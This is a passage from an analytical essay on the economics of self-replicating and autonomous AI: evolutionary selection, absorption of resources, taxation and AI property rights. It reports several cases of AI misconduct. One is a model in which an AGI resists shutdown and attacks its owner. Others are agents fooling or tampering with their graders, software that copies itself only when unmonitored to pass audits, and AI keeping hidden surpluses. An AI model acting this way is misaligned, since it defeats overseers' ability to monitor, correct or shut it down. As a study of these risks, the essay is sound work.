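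If buyers can recognize the variant, it trades at its own price. Suppose that price is zero. A firm that runs the variant on one unit of electricity gets 1.1 copies, which are worth nothing, and 0.9 units of consumer goods. The electricity costs 1, so the firm would lose 0.1 and leaves the machine off. The variant then dies out. The zero price is self-fulfilling, because a copy is worth nothing if nobody will want to run it.

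Even perfect knowledge isn't quite enough. Suppose every type of machine costs 1. The firm then gets 1.1 for the copies and 0.9 for the goods, which exactly covers the machine and the electricity, so it has no reason to leave the variant off, and the variant spreads. Ely and Szentes therefore prove only that some efficient equilibria are stable. In the one they construct, machines that copy themselves too much have lower prices.

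### When buyers can't tell machines apart

At the other extreme, buyers know nothing about the software. All machines sell at one price and get the same electricity, so a variant with h = 1.1 becomes 10 percent more numerous relative to ordinary machines in every generation. If it starts as 1 machine in 10,000, it is as common as the ordinary machines after about 97 generations. The next table shows people's consumption over this period, assuming firms run every machine they have.

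| Generation | Variants per ordinary machine | People's consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 80 | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 90 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| 97 | 1.04 | 0.54 |
| 102 | 1.67 | 0.09 |

People lose 4 percent of their consumption in the first 80 generations and almost all the rest in the next 22. Even a slightly greedy variant does this much damage because the number of machines grows until each gets just enough electricity to replace itself, which happens at H = 3.

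Ely and Szentes's own calculation covers only the start of the invasion, when the variant is too rare to affect prices, so the later rows depend on what firms do with surplus machines. If firms could scrap surplus machines for free, they would scrap both types at random. The variant would take over just as fast, but consumption would settle at about 0.90 until a greedier variant appeared. Ely and Szentes note that free scrapping complicates the analysis without changing its character.

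The end point, H = 3, is stable because no variant can make more copies there. Each machine has a third of a unit of electricity, enough to make one unit of output, so even the greediest software makes only one copy. Machines and electricity both have a price of zero. A firm gains nothing by giving a machine more power, because every machine is of the greediest type and would only build more machines. Hadfield and Koh call the result a "stark failure of the first welfare theorem".

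### Why almost-perfect monitoring fails

Ely and Szentes think the realistic case lies in between. Before buying a machine, people see a reading of how many copies its builder made, with an error of up to a in either direction. Builders of the ordinary type always give readings between 1 − a and 1 + a. To be as hard on the variant as possible, Ely and Szentes suppose that people destroy all the copies whenever the reading is above 1 + a, which an ordinary builder could never produce. Copies with a normal reading sell at the normal price. A variant then leaves, on average,

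$$h \times G(1 + a - h)$$

surviving copies, where G is the probability that the error is small enough to keep the reading in the normal range.

Suppose the monitoring error is at most 0.05 in either direction, is most likely to be near zero, and becomes steadily less likely toward both extremes. A variant that makes 1.02 copies gets caught 8 percent of the time and leaves 0.94 survivors on average, so it dies out. One that makes 1.002 copies gets caught only 0.08 percent of the time and leaves 1.0012, so it spreads. Reducing a variant's reproductive advantage to a tenth reduces its chance of getting caught to a hundredth. So however accurate the monitoring is, some variant is close enough to normal to spread, and only the equilibrium without human consumption is stable.

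The proof works only if the probability of an error tapers off as the error gets larger. If all errors up to 0.05 were equally likely, the variant with 1.002 copies would be caught 2 percent of the time and disappear. Ely and Szentes rule this out by assuming that the probability of an error changes smoothly with its size, which seems reasonable for most real measurements.

Their theorem establishes that a variant will spread, but it doesn't give the speed, and the speed depends heavily on the accuracy of the readings. With the same tapering errors, the fastest variant does as follows:

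| Largest error | Growth per generation | Generations from 1 in 10,000 to parity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 93 |
| 0.2 | 1.9% | 480 |
| 0.05 | 0.12% | 7,400 |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 184,000 |

The theorem is a poor guide to how urgent the problem is unless we also know how long a generation lasts. A span of 7,400 generations takes 7,400 years for factory robots that last a year, but only about ten months for software that copies itself every hour.

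### Audits, recalls and a clean copy

In the model, buyers expect no variants, so they treat every reading in the normal range as proof of an ordinary machine. A regulator who knows that variants exist could be stricter. If the largest error is 0.05, it would be enough to recall every machine whose reading is above a cutoff that 0.2 percent of ordinary machines exceed. The variant that makes 1.002 copies would then lose 0.53 percent of them. It makes 0.2 percent more copies than an ordinary machine but loses 0.33 percent more, so it shrinks. With these errors, the same rule stops variants of every size. Ordinary machines would have to make about 0.2 percent more copies to replace the recalled ones, which would reduce people's consumption by about the same percentage.

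This remedy is cheap, but it requires someone with authority over all firms. Most of the recalled machines would be perfectly good, and a firm that scrapped its own would bear the whole cost of protecting everyone else. The remedy also relies on accurate counts of copies. Software that made extra copies only when nobody was counting would pass every audit, and Ely and Szentes remark that more complex software would have more ways to invade.

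Another remedy is to stop variants from passing on their software. If firms installed software from one checked original on all new hardware, the variant's additional machines would be ordinary ones and the error would disappear after one generation. *Robot Evolution*, a paper on the ethics of robots that reproduce, similarly proposes that robots reproduce only in a central facility, where people would count them, test them before release and shut the process down if necessary. A checked original works well for a fixed program. It is less useful when AI helps to train its successors, which Ely and Szentes give as a present-day example of AI making AI. Each generation is then new, so there is no finished original to reinstall.

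Tyler Cowen raised other objections in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*. He suggested dropping the assumption of constant returns to scale, under which doubling both inputs doubles output, because rising costs would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing. But the fixed supply of electricity already limits the number of machines, and a slight variant can still outgrow the rest. Cowen also wanted a richer set of contracts between people and machines than a rule that people destroy any variant they detect. Contracts could not change the outcome in this model, because a machine's type is fixed and payment does not affect its behavior. Finally, he suggested that variants might multiply at the expense of other machines rather than people. This seems more promising, since AI systems that compete for the same chips may mostly displace one another.

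### Breeding or natural selection?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks makes a broader argument in which machines compete with people directly, which they never do in Ely and Szentes's model. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants spread faster than others. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which Hendrycks wrote with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, points out that these conditions apply to technologies as well as animals. Hendrycks argues that companies and governments will adopt whichever AI outperforms their rivals' AI and hand it more and more decisions. Since natural selection usually rewards selfishness, Hendrycks expects the winning AIs to be deceptive and to seek power.

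In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept the three conditions but dispute what follows from them. They observe that dogs meet all three, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders kill aggressive dogs or keep them from reproducing. The outcome depends on who controls reproduction. So far, people decide which AI systems to build, copy and withdraw, so AI is domesticated in this sense. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, since people also breed fighting dogs and may build AI weapons. But they see no reason to expect selfish AI unless AI "goes feral" and starts to reproduce without human supervision. If it did, they agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave.

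Competition between companies doesn't change Boudry and Friederich's view, because markets have made some dangerous technologies safer. Airlines compete on their safety records, and the security failures revealed by the Lockerbie bombing in 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, despite early warnings that competition would erode its standards. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate, partly because engineers don't understand how it works, but reply that breeders didn't know about DNA either. Some of the breeders' crops, including varieties of potato, turned out poisonous, but this didn't make their selection blind.

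The firms in Ely and Szentes's model choose which machines to buy and which to power, so by Boudry and Friederich's criterion they are breeders of a sort. The harmful variants still win because the firms see only imperfect readings and each one cares only about its own profit. The recall rule succeeds because it culls on suspicion, as dog breeders do. Human control over copying can therefore protect people if someone uses it for everyone's benefit, not just one firm's.

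### A market for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) shows how a market can select for something nobody wants. The experiment used populations of 20 AI agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units. In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned 100 units for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a rewritten version of one from the five most profitable survivors.

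In one market, a wrong answer cost 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (roughly, a word or part of a word) they wrote. At first they wrote 309 tokens per answer on average. An agent that kept this up would lose 209 units a round and go bankrupt in the fifth. By the end, the average had fallen to 160 tokens and accuracy to 10 percent, because the model needs to write out its working to get long multiplications right. Surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, every remaining agent descended from a single founder.

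The agents knew nothing about the payment rules and got no feedback, so they couldn't have been gaming the market. In a third setting, the researchers removed two agents at random each round, and accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent. The rise could be chance, but it suggests that rewriting prompts tends, if anything, to improve them. The collapse in the second market therefore came from selection.

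This is a fair illustration of the opaque case, in which buyers pay the same whatever they get. It's weaker evidence about Ely and Szentes's main result, because Pilgrim and colleagues tested only two markets, one that penalized every wrong answer and one that penalized none. They also did all the copying themselves and used a single model, and each agent passed on only a paragraph of text. Still, charging for computing is normal in business, and nobody checks the answers in some kinds of work. In those cases, a firm that cuts its costs could select for bad answers without noticing.

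### Would helping people pay off for AI?

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, find that selection might work in people's favor because people can restore AI systems after a failure and may prefer to restore the ones that helped them. In their model, aligned AI systems spend resources on helping people, while others spend everything on copying themselves. Systems that share the same underlying model form a lineage and tend to fail together.

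In an illustrative example, a self-copying system leaves three copies in an ordinary year and an aligned one leaves two. Every fourth year, a shared failure wipes out the self-copying systems, while people restore each aligned system once. A lineage without aligned systems dies in the first bad year. A fully aligned lineage grows eightfold in four years, and one that is three quarters aligned grows about 8.5-fold, the most any mix can achieve. Helping people therefore acts as insurance, slowing growth in ordinary years but letting the lineage survive bad ones. But if half of the self-copying systems survived the failure, a lineage would grow fastest with no aligned systems at all, whether the survivors restored themselves or people restored them by mistake.

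Lo and Zhao think that AI could learn to recover from failures without people, and that there could be too many AI systems for people to restore. People may also stop checking which systems deserve help, since checking takes effort and everyone shares the benefit. Even if selection keeps some AI aligned, this may not be enough to stop the human population from declining. The protection lasts longest when AI can't restore itself at all, because AI then declines along with the human population.

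Penalties can backfire too. Lo and Zhao show that when checks are imperfect, harsh penalties can make it more profitable to look aligned or to evade the checks than to be aligned. They mention an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 AI agents put much of their activity into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Boudry and Friederich had objected that the argument is circular, because an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish. Lo and Zhao's result doesn't depend on any intention to deceive, because systems that happen to look better than they are get past the checks and leave more copies.

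### How would anyone know that AI had gone feral?

Much of the remaining disagreement concerns how close AI is to reproducing outside human control. In a 2026 paper, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels drew a distinction similar to Boudry and Friederich's. Their summary, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. According to Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want central human control over AI reproduction to be "absolute and complete". In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry agreed that the evolutionary danger deserves more attention but thought an ecosystem scenario was further away than they suggest. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller,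 Steels and Szathmáry invoked the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm.

The recall rule above looks cost-effective on paper, but a regulator would first have to know when to apply it. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the line between breeder and ecosystem will be hard to enforce without measurable thresholds. They propose adding an "evolvability risk assessment" to existing AI risk management. Assessors would examine the whole system around a model, not just the model's abilities, to see whether it has what evolution requires. On Ely and Szentes's account, assessors should also measure how many copies each system leaves, since an average only slightly above one is enough for it to spread.

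## What follows if AI uses up resources for its own ends?

A machine that builds more of itself uses up output that people could have consumed, whether or not it has goals. Korinek (2018) based a model on this observation in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, several years before Ely and Szentes wrote theirs. He calls the output that a person or a machine uses to maintain, improve or multiply itself "absorption", and asks how many people and machines an economy can support when both absorb what it produces.

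The public sources for Korinek's model are slides from talks in 2018 and 2019 and articles by the University of Virginia's business school, where he teaches. His CV (Korinek, 2025) still lists "The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents" as a working paper, and he doesn't seem to have published the full text. The slides give results without proofs, so the results are worth testing with numerical examples.

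### People and machines in the same equations

Korinek replaces the separate columns for people and machines with a single description. Both are entities of some type i, where i is h for humans or m for machines. Both supply work, and output depends on that work and on a fixed input T, such as land or energy, that nobody can make more of:

$$Y = F(A^h L^h,\; A^m L^m,\; T)$$

L is the amount of work that each type does, and A is how productive that work is. People and machines absorb all the output between them:

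$$X^h + X^m = Y, \qquad X^i = x^i N^i$$

N is the number of entities of a type, and x is what each of them absorbs. The last equation makes the size of each population depend on what its members absorb:

$$N^i_{t+1} = G^i(x^i)\, N^i_t$$

If G is 1.02, the population grows by 2 percent a year. The subsistence level, s, is the amount of absorption at which G equals 1. A type whose members keep getting less than s dies out.

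The model still has no term for a machine's goals. Korinek thinks it needs none, because describing an entity as maximizing its utility is mathematically equivalent to describing it as maximizing its growth. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)* (Korinek, 2019) also cites a claim by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a sufficiently intelligent machine will try to preserve itself, improve itself and gather resources, whatever its final goal is. In Ely and Szentes's model, selection leads to much the same behavior without any goal.

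The growth equation is so general that it looks the same for a server farm that a company expands to please its customers and for one that expands itself. The model can therefore describe where the output goes, but not who decided to send it there.

Ordinary capital and horses both fit in as special cases. Horses ate oats and supplied pulling power, and for centuries both horses and people benefited. Then tractors replaced horses on farms, and the number of horses in the United States collapsed. Korinek quotes the economist Wassily Leontief, who predicted in 1983 that people would lose their importance in production in the same way.

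### Competing for a fixed amount of land

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that populations grow until the food supply limits them. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek applies this idea to the centuries before industrialization, when land was scarce but people could always have more children, so land was valuable and labor was cheap. Machines that do human work could make labor plentiful again.

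Suppose that output is

$$Y = 100\sqrt{N}$$

where N counts people and machines as equal workers and the 100 reflects a fixed amount of land. A person needs 1 unit a year to live, and a machine needs 0.5 for power and repairs. With competition, the wage is whatever one more worker adds to output, which is 50/√N, and the landowners get the rest.

| Workers | Output | Wage | Land rent |
|---|---|---|---|
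| 1,600 | 4,000 | 1.25 | 2,000 |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 1.00 | 2,500 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.50 | 5,000 |

If people were the only workers, the number living on wages would stop growing at 2,500, when the wage is 1 and just covers a person's needs. But a machine costs only 0.5 to run, so machines multiply until there are 10,000 workers, people and machines together, and the wage is 0.5. Anyone who wants a job at that wage can have one, but people can't live on it.

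Land rent is now 5,000 units. If people own the land, 5,000 of them can live on the rent without working. If they also work, each earns another 0.5, and their number can rise to 10,000. At that point people have replaced machines in every job. With these numbers, the economy is then the same as if machines had never been invented, and the land supports the same number of people.

If machines own the land, the rent pays for more machines. Their number rises to 40,000 and output to 20,000. Each machine gets 0.25 in wages and 0.25 in rent, which together just cover its upkeep. A human worker would earn 0.25.

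When people own the land, it doesn't matter who owns the machines, because each machine earns 0.5 and uses up 0.5. Korinek points out that one could describe these machines as human property or as "emancipated but broke", and the quantities would be the same. On this account, whether AI is capital or an agent affects how much people get only when AI obtains more than its upkeep.

The result for wages requires only the machines, not people, to multiply until they are poor. People today don't do so, and Korinek treats Malthusian population growth as one of several versions of the model, which he thinks is mainly relevant to less developed countries. If 1,000 people own all the land and don't want to become more numerous, each gets 5 units of rent and 0.5 in wages and lives well. People without land can't live on their wages, whether or not the human population grows.

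### From mutual benefit to competition

Korinek at first called the full set of steady combinations of people and machines the "Malthusian frontier" and later the "absorption frontier". Its shape depends on how good the machines are. The next table uses the same economy, and its last column shows machines that each do the work of two people but need no extra upkeep.

| Machines | People, if a machine equals one worker | People, if a machine equals two workers |
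|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 | 9,600 | 12,500 |
| 13,333 | 7,900 | 13,333 |
| 25,000 | 4,700 | 12,500 |
| 40,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 80,000 | – | 0 |

In the middle column, machines compete with people from the beginning. In the last column, the first 13,333 machines allow the number of people to rise by a third, but each additional machine uses up more than it adds.

Korinek gives a condition for this early phase of mutual benefit. If land receives a fraction α of output, as in a Cobb–Douglas function, machines help people when

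$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{A^m}{s^m} > \frac{A^h}{s^h}$$

When 10,000 people fill the land, each produces 1 unit on average, just enough to live on. Because the land is crowded, one more worker adds only 0.5. A machine as productive as one worker also adds 0.5, which equals its upkeep, so both sides of the inequality equal 1. A machine as productive as two workers adds 1, which leaves 0.5 for people after upkeep.

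Where the economy ends up on the frontier depends on who owns the land. In the last column, there are 13,333 machines when people own all the land, 25,000 when they own 80 percent of it, and 40,000 when they own about 56 percent. So people could give up some of their land and still be as numerous as they were before machines existed, although they would have done better to keep it.

Korinek distinguishes between machines gaining resources such as land within the system of property rights and gaining them outside it. Within it, they might start with some wealth, or build it up because they are more productive or more patient than people. Outside it, they might outwit people or use force. He mentions computer viruses as an existing example of software that takes resources without paying.

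There is also a less dramatic way, which Korinek calls "agency rents". An AI system whose owner can't watch it work could keep a surplus, as the agent with the bonus did, and use it to run more copies of itself. The economy would then move toward the machines' end of the frontier, even though people still held all the legal titles. This seems the most realistic of the three ways, since it requires no theft or change in the law. But the agent with the bonus wanted money, so the argument needs a reason why an AI system would need a surplus.

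As machines improve, the pressure on wages grows. When machines are ten times as productive as people and still need only 0.5 units of upkeep, a person's wage falls to 0.05 or less. Korinek states a general result, which he calls the "Iron Law of Population", with "Law of Iron Population" as the alternative name. If machine productivity keeps growing, human wages and the human population both fall toward zero unless one of three conditions holds:

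- Machines have no property rights, so people stay at their best point on the frontier.
- Machines have no use for the scarce inputs that people's goods require. They might run on desert sunlight, for instance, and leave the farmland alone.
- Machines can't do without something that only people can make.

This law is too strong in the example. Suppose again that a machine does the work of ten people, and that people keep a tenth of the land while machines own the rest. That tenth supports about 9,800 people, nearly as many as all the land did without machines. Their wages are close to zero, but they can live on the rent from their land because the land is good and the economy is very productive. People therefore die out only if they keep losing land until they have almost none. Whether they would sell it, and to whom, depends on how much people and machines each save, which is a question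 about AI as an owner of property.

### An economy without people

The economy with 40,000 machines and no people still works. Every machine has a job, firms sell everything they produce, and output is twice as high as it was when people owned the land. Machines buy the output as electricity, spare parts and new machines. Korinek therefore rejects the idea that an economy needs people to provide demand, saying in an article by the Darden School of Business that "an economy of the machines, by the machines and for the machines is possible."

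*Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay on the economist Alex Imas's blog, describes the opposite outcome, in which output shrinks even though the technology has improved. If most people lose their income, and the few who still have money already own everything they want, firms can't sell their goods, so they cut production and investment.

These two predictions rest on different assumptions about who can buy. In the essay, only people are final buyers. In Korinek's economy, machines spend whatever they earn, so demand can't run short. If machines began to spend on themselves, the economy could therefore avoid the slump that would otherwise have made falling wages obvious to everyone.

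Korinek claims only that such an economy is feasible. The example assumes that machines can do every job, including mining the metals and repairing the power lines, and need nothing from people. Horses could not have run an economy without people, because they couldn't do most of the work. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a later lecture that shares its title with the NBER article, Korinek argues that no economic law requires technology to create jobs. He thinks it did so in the past because human labor was the bottleneck.

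### Machine absorption in the national accounts

Korinek thinks the beginnings of all this are visible in official statistics. For the second quarter of 2018, he relabels the US national accounts as follows, with amounts at annual rates:

| Official category | Korinek's label | Trillions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| National income | Income of humans | 17.4 | 84% of GNP |
| Depreciation | Income of machines | 3.3 | 16% of GNP |
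| Consumption | Human absorption | 13.9 | 68% of GDP |
| Investment | Machine absorption | 3.6 | 18% of GDP |
| Government | Shared absorption | 3.5 | 17% of GDP |

(The last three shares add up to more than 100 percent because the country imported more than it exported. GNP, or gross national product, differs slightly from GDP because it counts the income of a country's residents, wherever they earn it.)

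Economists usually treat depreciation as a cost of production, but here it is what machines need to keep operating. Korinek adds that these figures greatly understate what AI absorbs, because firms record most of it as running costs. The electricity for a data center, for example, is never counted as investment.

The relabeling is consistent, but the 18 percent is not evidence that machines pursue their own ends. Firms replace their machines because they expect customers to pay for what the machines make, and most of those customers are people or sell to people. The two economies with identical GDPs also invested the same share of output, although people controlled all the output in only one of them.

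Investment statistics also include much that has nothing to do with AI, such as new houses. The Darden School of Business reports that technology companies spent $20 billion on server farms in 2018, about 0.6 percent of the investment in the table. Korinek is right about running costs, but they don't show that AI uses resources for its own ends either, because the electricity that powers a search engine serves its users and advertisers.

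Other signs Korinek mentions have the same weakness. Programmers' pay and land prices in Silicon Valley were rising, labor's share of income was falling, and technology companies were piling up savings. He says only that these developments are consistent with the rise of artificially intelligent agents, but they are equally consistent with a profitable industry owned entirely by people.

In *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, Korinek (2018) argues that growth is "entity-specific", because people and machines buy different things whose prices change at different rates. If spending on machines rises 5 percent while machines become 10 percent cheaper, machine absorption grows almost 17 percent. If household spending rises 4 percent and prices rise 3 percent, human absorption grows about 1 percent. According to the Darden article, Korinek estimated that the machine economy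 had grown at double-digit rates over the previous decade while the human economy had almost stagnated. But a rapid fall in the price of computers would produce such a gap even if every computer did exactly what its owner wanted.

Korinek's best candidate for an artificial agent in 2018 was the technology company, which uses large amounts of resources to maintain and improve itself, accumulates wealth, and gives its shareholders little control. In Darden School of Business' *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, he argues that a human-centered way of thinking hides how much algorithms influence people, using Facebook's News Feed as his example. Shareholders do have limited control, and a feed can change what its users believe. But the people who run such a company decide where its money goes, and shareholders can sell their shares and spend the proceeds. Showing machine agency would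 require finding spending that no owner or manager had approved and that never led to anything a person wanted.

### Three ways to protect people

Korinek attributes the danger to the scarcity of resources that nobody can produce more of. If land and energy were unlimited, machines could multiply without taking anything from people. Because land and energy are limited, he lists three policies in response.

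One option is a regular subsistence income for everybody. In the example, a worker who earns 0.5 needs another 0.5, and the land rent of 5,000 would pay for 10,000 of these supplements. Korinek notes that technology might make the incomes cheaper to provide. If food and housing became so cheap that a person could live on 0.5, the wage alone would be enough.

A tax on land is a good way to raise the money because it doesn't reduce the amount of land, whereas a tax on machines would make people build fewer of them. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* that, under plausible conditions, taxes that don't distort the economy could fund compensation for people who would otherwise lose, even if machines came to dominate human labor.

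Korinek's second policy is a "human reservation", in which people get restricted property rights. He doesn't specify the restrictions, but the obvious one is that people could not sell their property to machines. The calculation with a tenth of the land suggests that a small reservation might be enough, if the economy is productive and the machines respect the boundary. History gives reason to doubt the second condition, since the US government promised reservations to Native American nations and then repeatedly shrank them when settlers wanted the land.

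The third policy is to steer innovation toward technologies that complement workers instead of replacing them. Korinek has since worked with Stiglitz on how to do this. In terms of the Iron Law, the aim would be to keep people necessary for something that machines need. This might slow the fall in wages, but it would be hard to sustain once machines can learn any skill, because every firm would gain by automating the last human task.

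Korinek returned to the problem in 2026 with the economist Lee Lockwood. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, they consider a late stage in which autonomous AGI systems produce most economic value and also absorb a growing share of resources. A tax on human consumption would then leave much of the economy untaxed. They treat taxing AGI as an "optimal harvesting problem", like deciding how many fish to catch each year, and find that the best tax rate depends on how heavily people discount the future.

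Suppose AGI systems hold resources worth 100 units and reinvest everything, so that their holdings grow 10 percent a year. A yearly tax of 10 percent of their holdings always raises 10 units and keeps the holdings at 100. A tax of 4 percent raises only 4 units at first, but the holdings grow 6 percent a year, and after about 16 years the lower tax raises more each year. Patient people would prefer the lower rate. But after those 16 years it leaves the AGI systems with about 250 units instead of 100, which matters if they might one day refuse to pay.

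Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, say only that taxing what AGI accumulates may become desirable in the longer term. But the case for the tax is strongest when AGI systems control a large part of the economy, and by then a government may no longer be able to collect it.

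## What would follow if AI could own property?

If AI systems could keep what they earned, AGI systems could legally come to hold much of the economy's wealth. They could work, invest and buy things as people do, without having to outwit an owner or hide earnings. How much wealth each one accumulated would depend mostly on how much it spent, and some might reinvest almost everything they earned.

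### The most patient saver gets the capital

In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that in an economy where some families are more patient than others, the patient ones would end up rich and the rest would live at subsistence level. *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium* (Becker, 1980) proves a version of this conjecture for households that can't borrow against their future wages. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

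This happens because a household keeps saving as long as capital returns more than the household demands for waiting. Suppose people demand 5 percent a year and AI systems only 2 percent. Each additional machine lowers the return on all of them. Once the return drops below 5 percent, people start spending their savings, while AI systems keep adding machines until the return reaches 2 percent. The table shows the result if capital receives a third of output, 5 percent of it wears out every year, and the number of workers stays the same.

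| | Only people own capital | AI systems can own it too |
|---|---|---|
| Return on capital | 5% | 2% |
| Capital | 400 | 683 |
| Output | 120 | 143 |
| Wages | 80 | 96 |
| People's income from capital | 20 | 0 |
| AI's income from capital | 0 | 14 |
| People's total income | 100 | 96 |

People eventually own nothing, but their income is only 4 percent lower because the additional machines raise wages by a fifth. They also benefit from spending their savings in the meantime. The loss is this small only if machines still need workers. If machines could do every job, people who had spent their savings would have no wages to live on.

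In an economy of that kind, such as the one where Y = 0.5K, the return never falls, so people may never want to run down their savings. They can still fall behind. If AI systems start with 1 percent of all wealth, they catch up with people after

$$T = \frac{\ln 99}{\ln\left(\frac{1+a}{1+h}\right)}$$

years, where a is the yearly growth of AI's wealth and h that of people's.

| AI's wealth grows | People's wealth grows | Years until equal, if AI starts with 1% | Years until equal, if AI starts with 0.01% |
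|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 159 | 318 |
| 20% | 10% | 53 | 106 |
| 5% | 4% | 480 | 962 |
| 5% | 5% | Never | Never |

In the first row, everyone earns 5 percent, but people consume three fifths of their return while AI reinvests all of its own. If AI starts with a hundredth as much, it needs only twice as long, so its small start doesn't protect people for long. People are completely protected if they save as much as AI does.

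If people and AI earn the same return on their wealth, a higher return doesn't help people keep pace with AI. In the household model with logarithmic utility, wealth grows each year by a factor of β(1 + r), where β is the owner's discount factor and r is the return. The ratio of AI's wealth to people's is therefore multiplied each year by AI's β divided by people's β, whatever r is.

People can fall behind AI without becoming poor, though. In the first row, by the time AI catches up with them, people are 23 times as rich as they were at the start. They would suffer mainly where they and AI bid for the same scarce thing, such as the land in Korinek's example.

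AI's share of wealth also differs from its share of income. If capital receives 40 percent of income and AI owns half the capital, AI gets 20 percent, plus whatever it earns by working. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, tries to track such a shift by giving AGI-owned capital its own term:

$$Q = A\,L^{\alpha}\,L_{AGI}^{\beta}\,K^{\gamma}\,K_{AGI}^{\delta}$$

He measures power by the share of income that goes to AGI labor and AGI capital. With this formula, that share stays at (β + δ)/(α + β + γ + δ) however much AGI accumulates, so the measure can't show AGI taking over. The formula also implies that an economy in which AGI owned nothing would produce nothing. Adding AI's capital to people's and measuring each side's share of the total avoids both problems.

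### A taste for accumulation

No human fortune has ever taken over the economy this way. In a 2026 discussion with Patel and Imas, Trammell said this was because the owners died, and then their heirs squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Patel added that before index funds existed, heirs such as the Rockefellers could not buy a slice of the whole economy. Most of today's value comes from a small part of the economy of a century ago, and an investor who missed that part fell behind. An AI system need not die and could hold an index fund forever.

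Trammell also distinguished preferring human services from never tiring of what capital can buy. Someone who prefers a human therapist to a machine has no particular reason to save less. The second trait matters more, because people who always want more of what capital can buy, for example to explore the universe, save more than others and own most of the wealth in the long run. Since they spend almost nothing on human work, labor's share of income falls toward zero.

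Imas thought that people who keep investing instead of consuming were rare. He said the great industrialists of the past wanted admiration, so they eventually bought things and built libraries. He also argued that if most people had all the capital goods they wanted, returns would fall, and the rich would have less reason to invest and more reason to consume. Patel thought a few exceptions might be enough, because their part of the economy would grow faster than the rest, and Imas had no answer to this.

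Their exchange about interest rates shows why the exceptions could become richer than everyone else. Trammell imagined one robot becoming 100 within a year while the number of ballet performances stayed the same. If the price of a performance also rises from one robot to 100, saving for a year buys no more ballet, but it gives someone who wants robots 100 times as many. High returns are therefore worth most to people who would still want more robots when robots are plentiful, whether or not they also enjoy the ballet.

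Patel expected AI to fit this description better than rich people do. He argued that firms and AI systems that grow will become more common than those that don't, so whatever preferences go with growth will spread. Imas said he saw no reason why a fully autonomous AI would prefer to deal with people.

Patel asked how a spacecraft that builds copies of itself in other solar systems would show up in GDP. Trammell replied that GDP counts only final consumption and investment. If people recognized the spacecraft as a person that owns itself, its spending on a "baby" spacecraft could count toward GDP. If the accounts left the spacecraft out, he thought, labor's share could remain high "the way we usually count it." In that case the official figures would describe the human economy accurately, but most resources would be outside it.

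### Something to lose

Several authors recommend allowing AI to own property as a way to protect people, though this seems odd given these prospects. The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have worked out the argument in the most detail. Their *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) proposes that AGI systems should be able to make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them. Corporations already have these rights almost everywhere.

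Salib and Goldstein start from what happens without such rights. In their example, a company owns an AGI whose goals overlap with its own by 40 percent and would rather have a new one whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The old system can't achieve its goals once the company shuts it down, so it has a reason to resist, and its resistance gives people a stronger reason to shut it down. They model this as a game. If neither side attacks, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with a third of what they would have had if neither had attacked.

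Threatening AGI with punishment wouldn't deter it from attacking, since it already expects to be shut down. A contract in which both sides promise not to attack wouldn't help either, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. But courts could enforce small bargains. For example, AGI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. In the model, each bargain is worth 3 to each side, and they can keep making bargains as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 bargains, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have seized.

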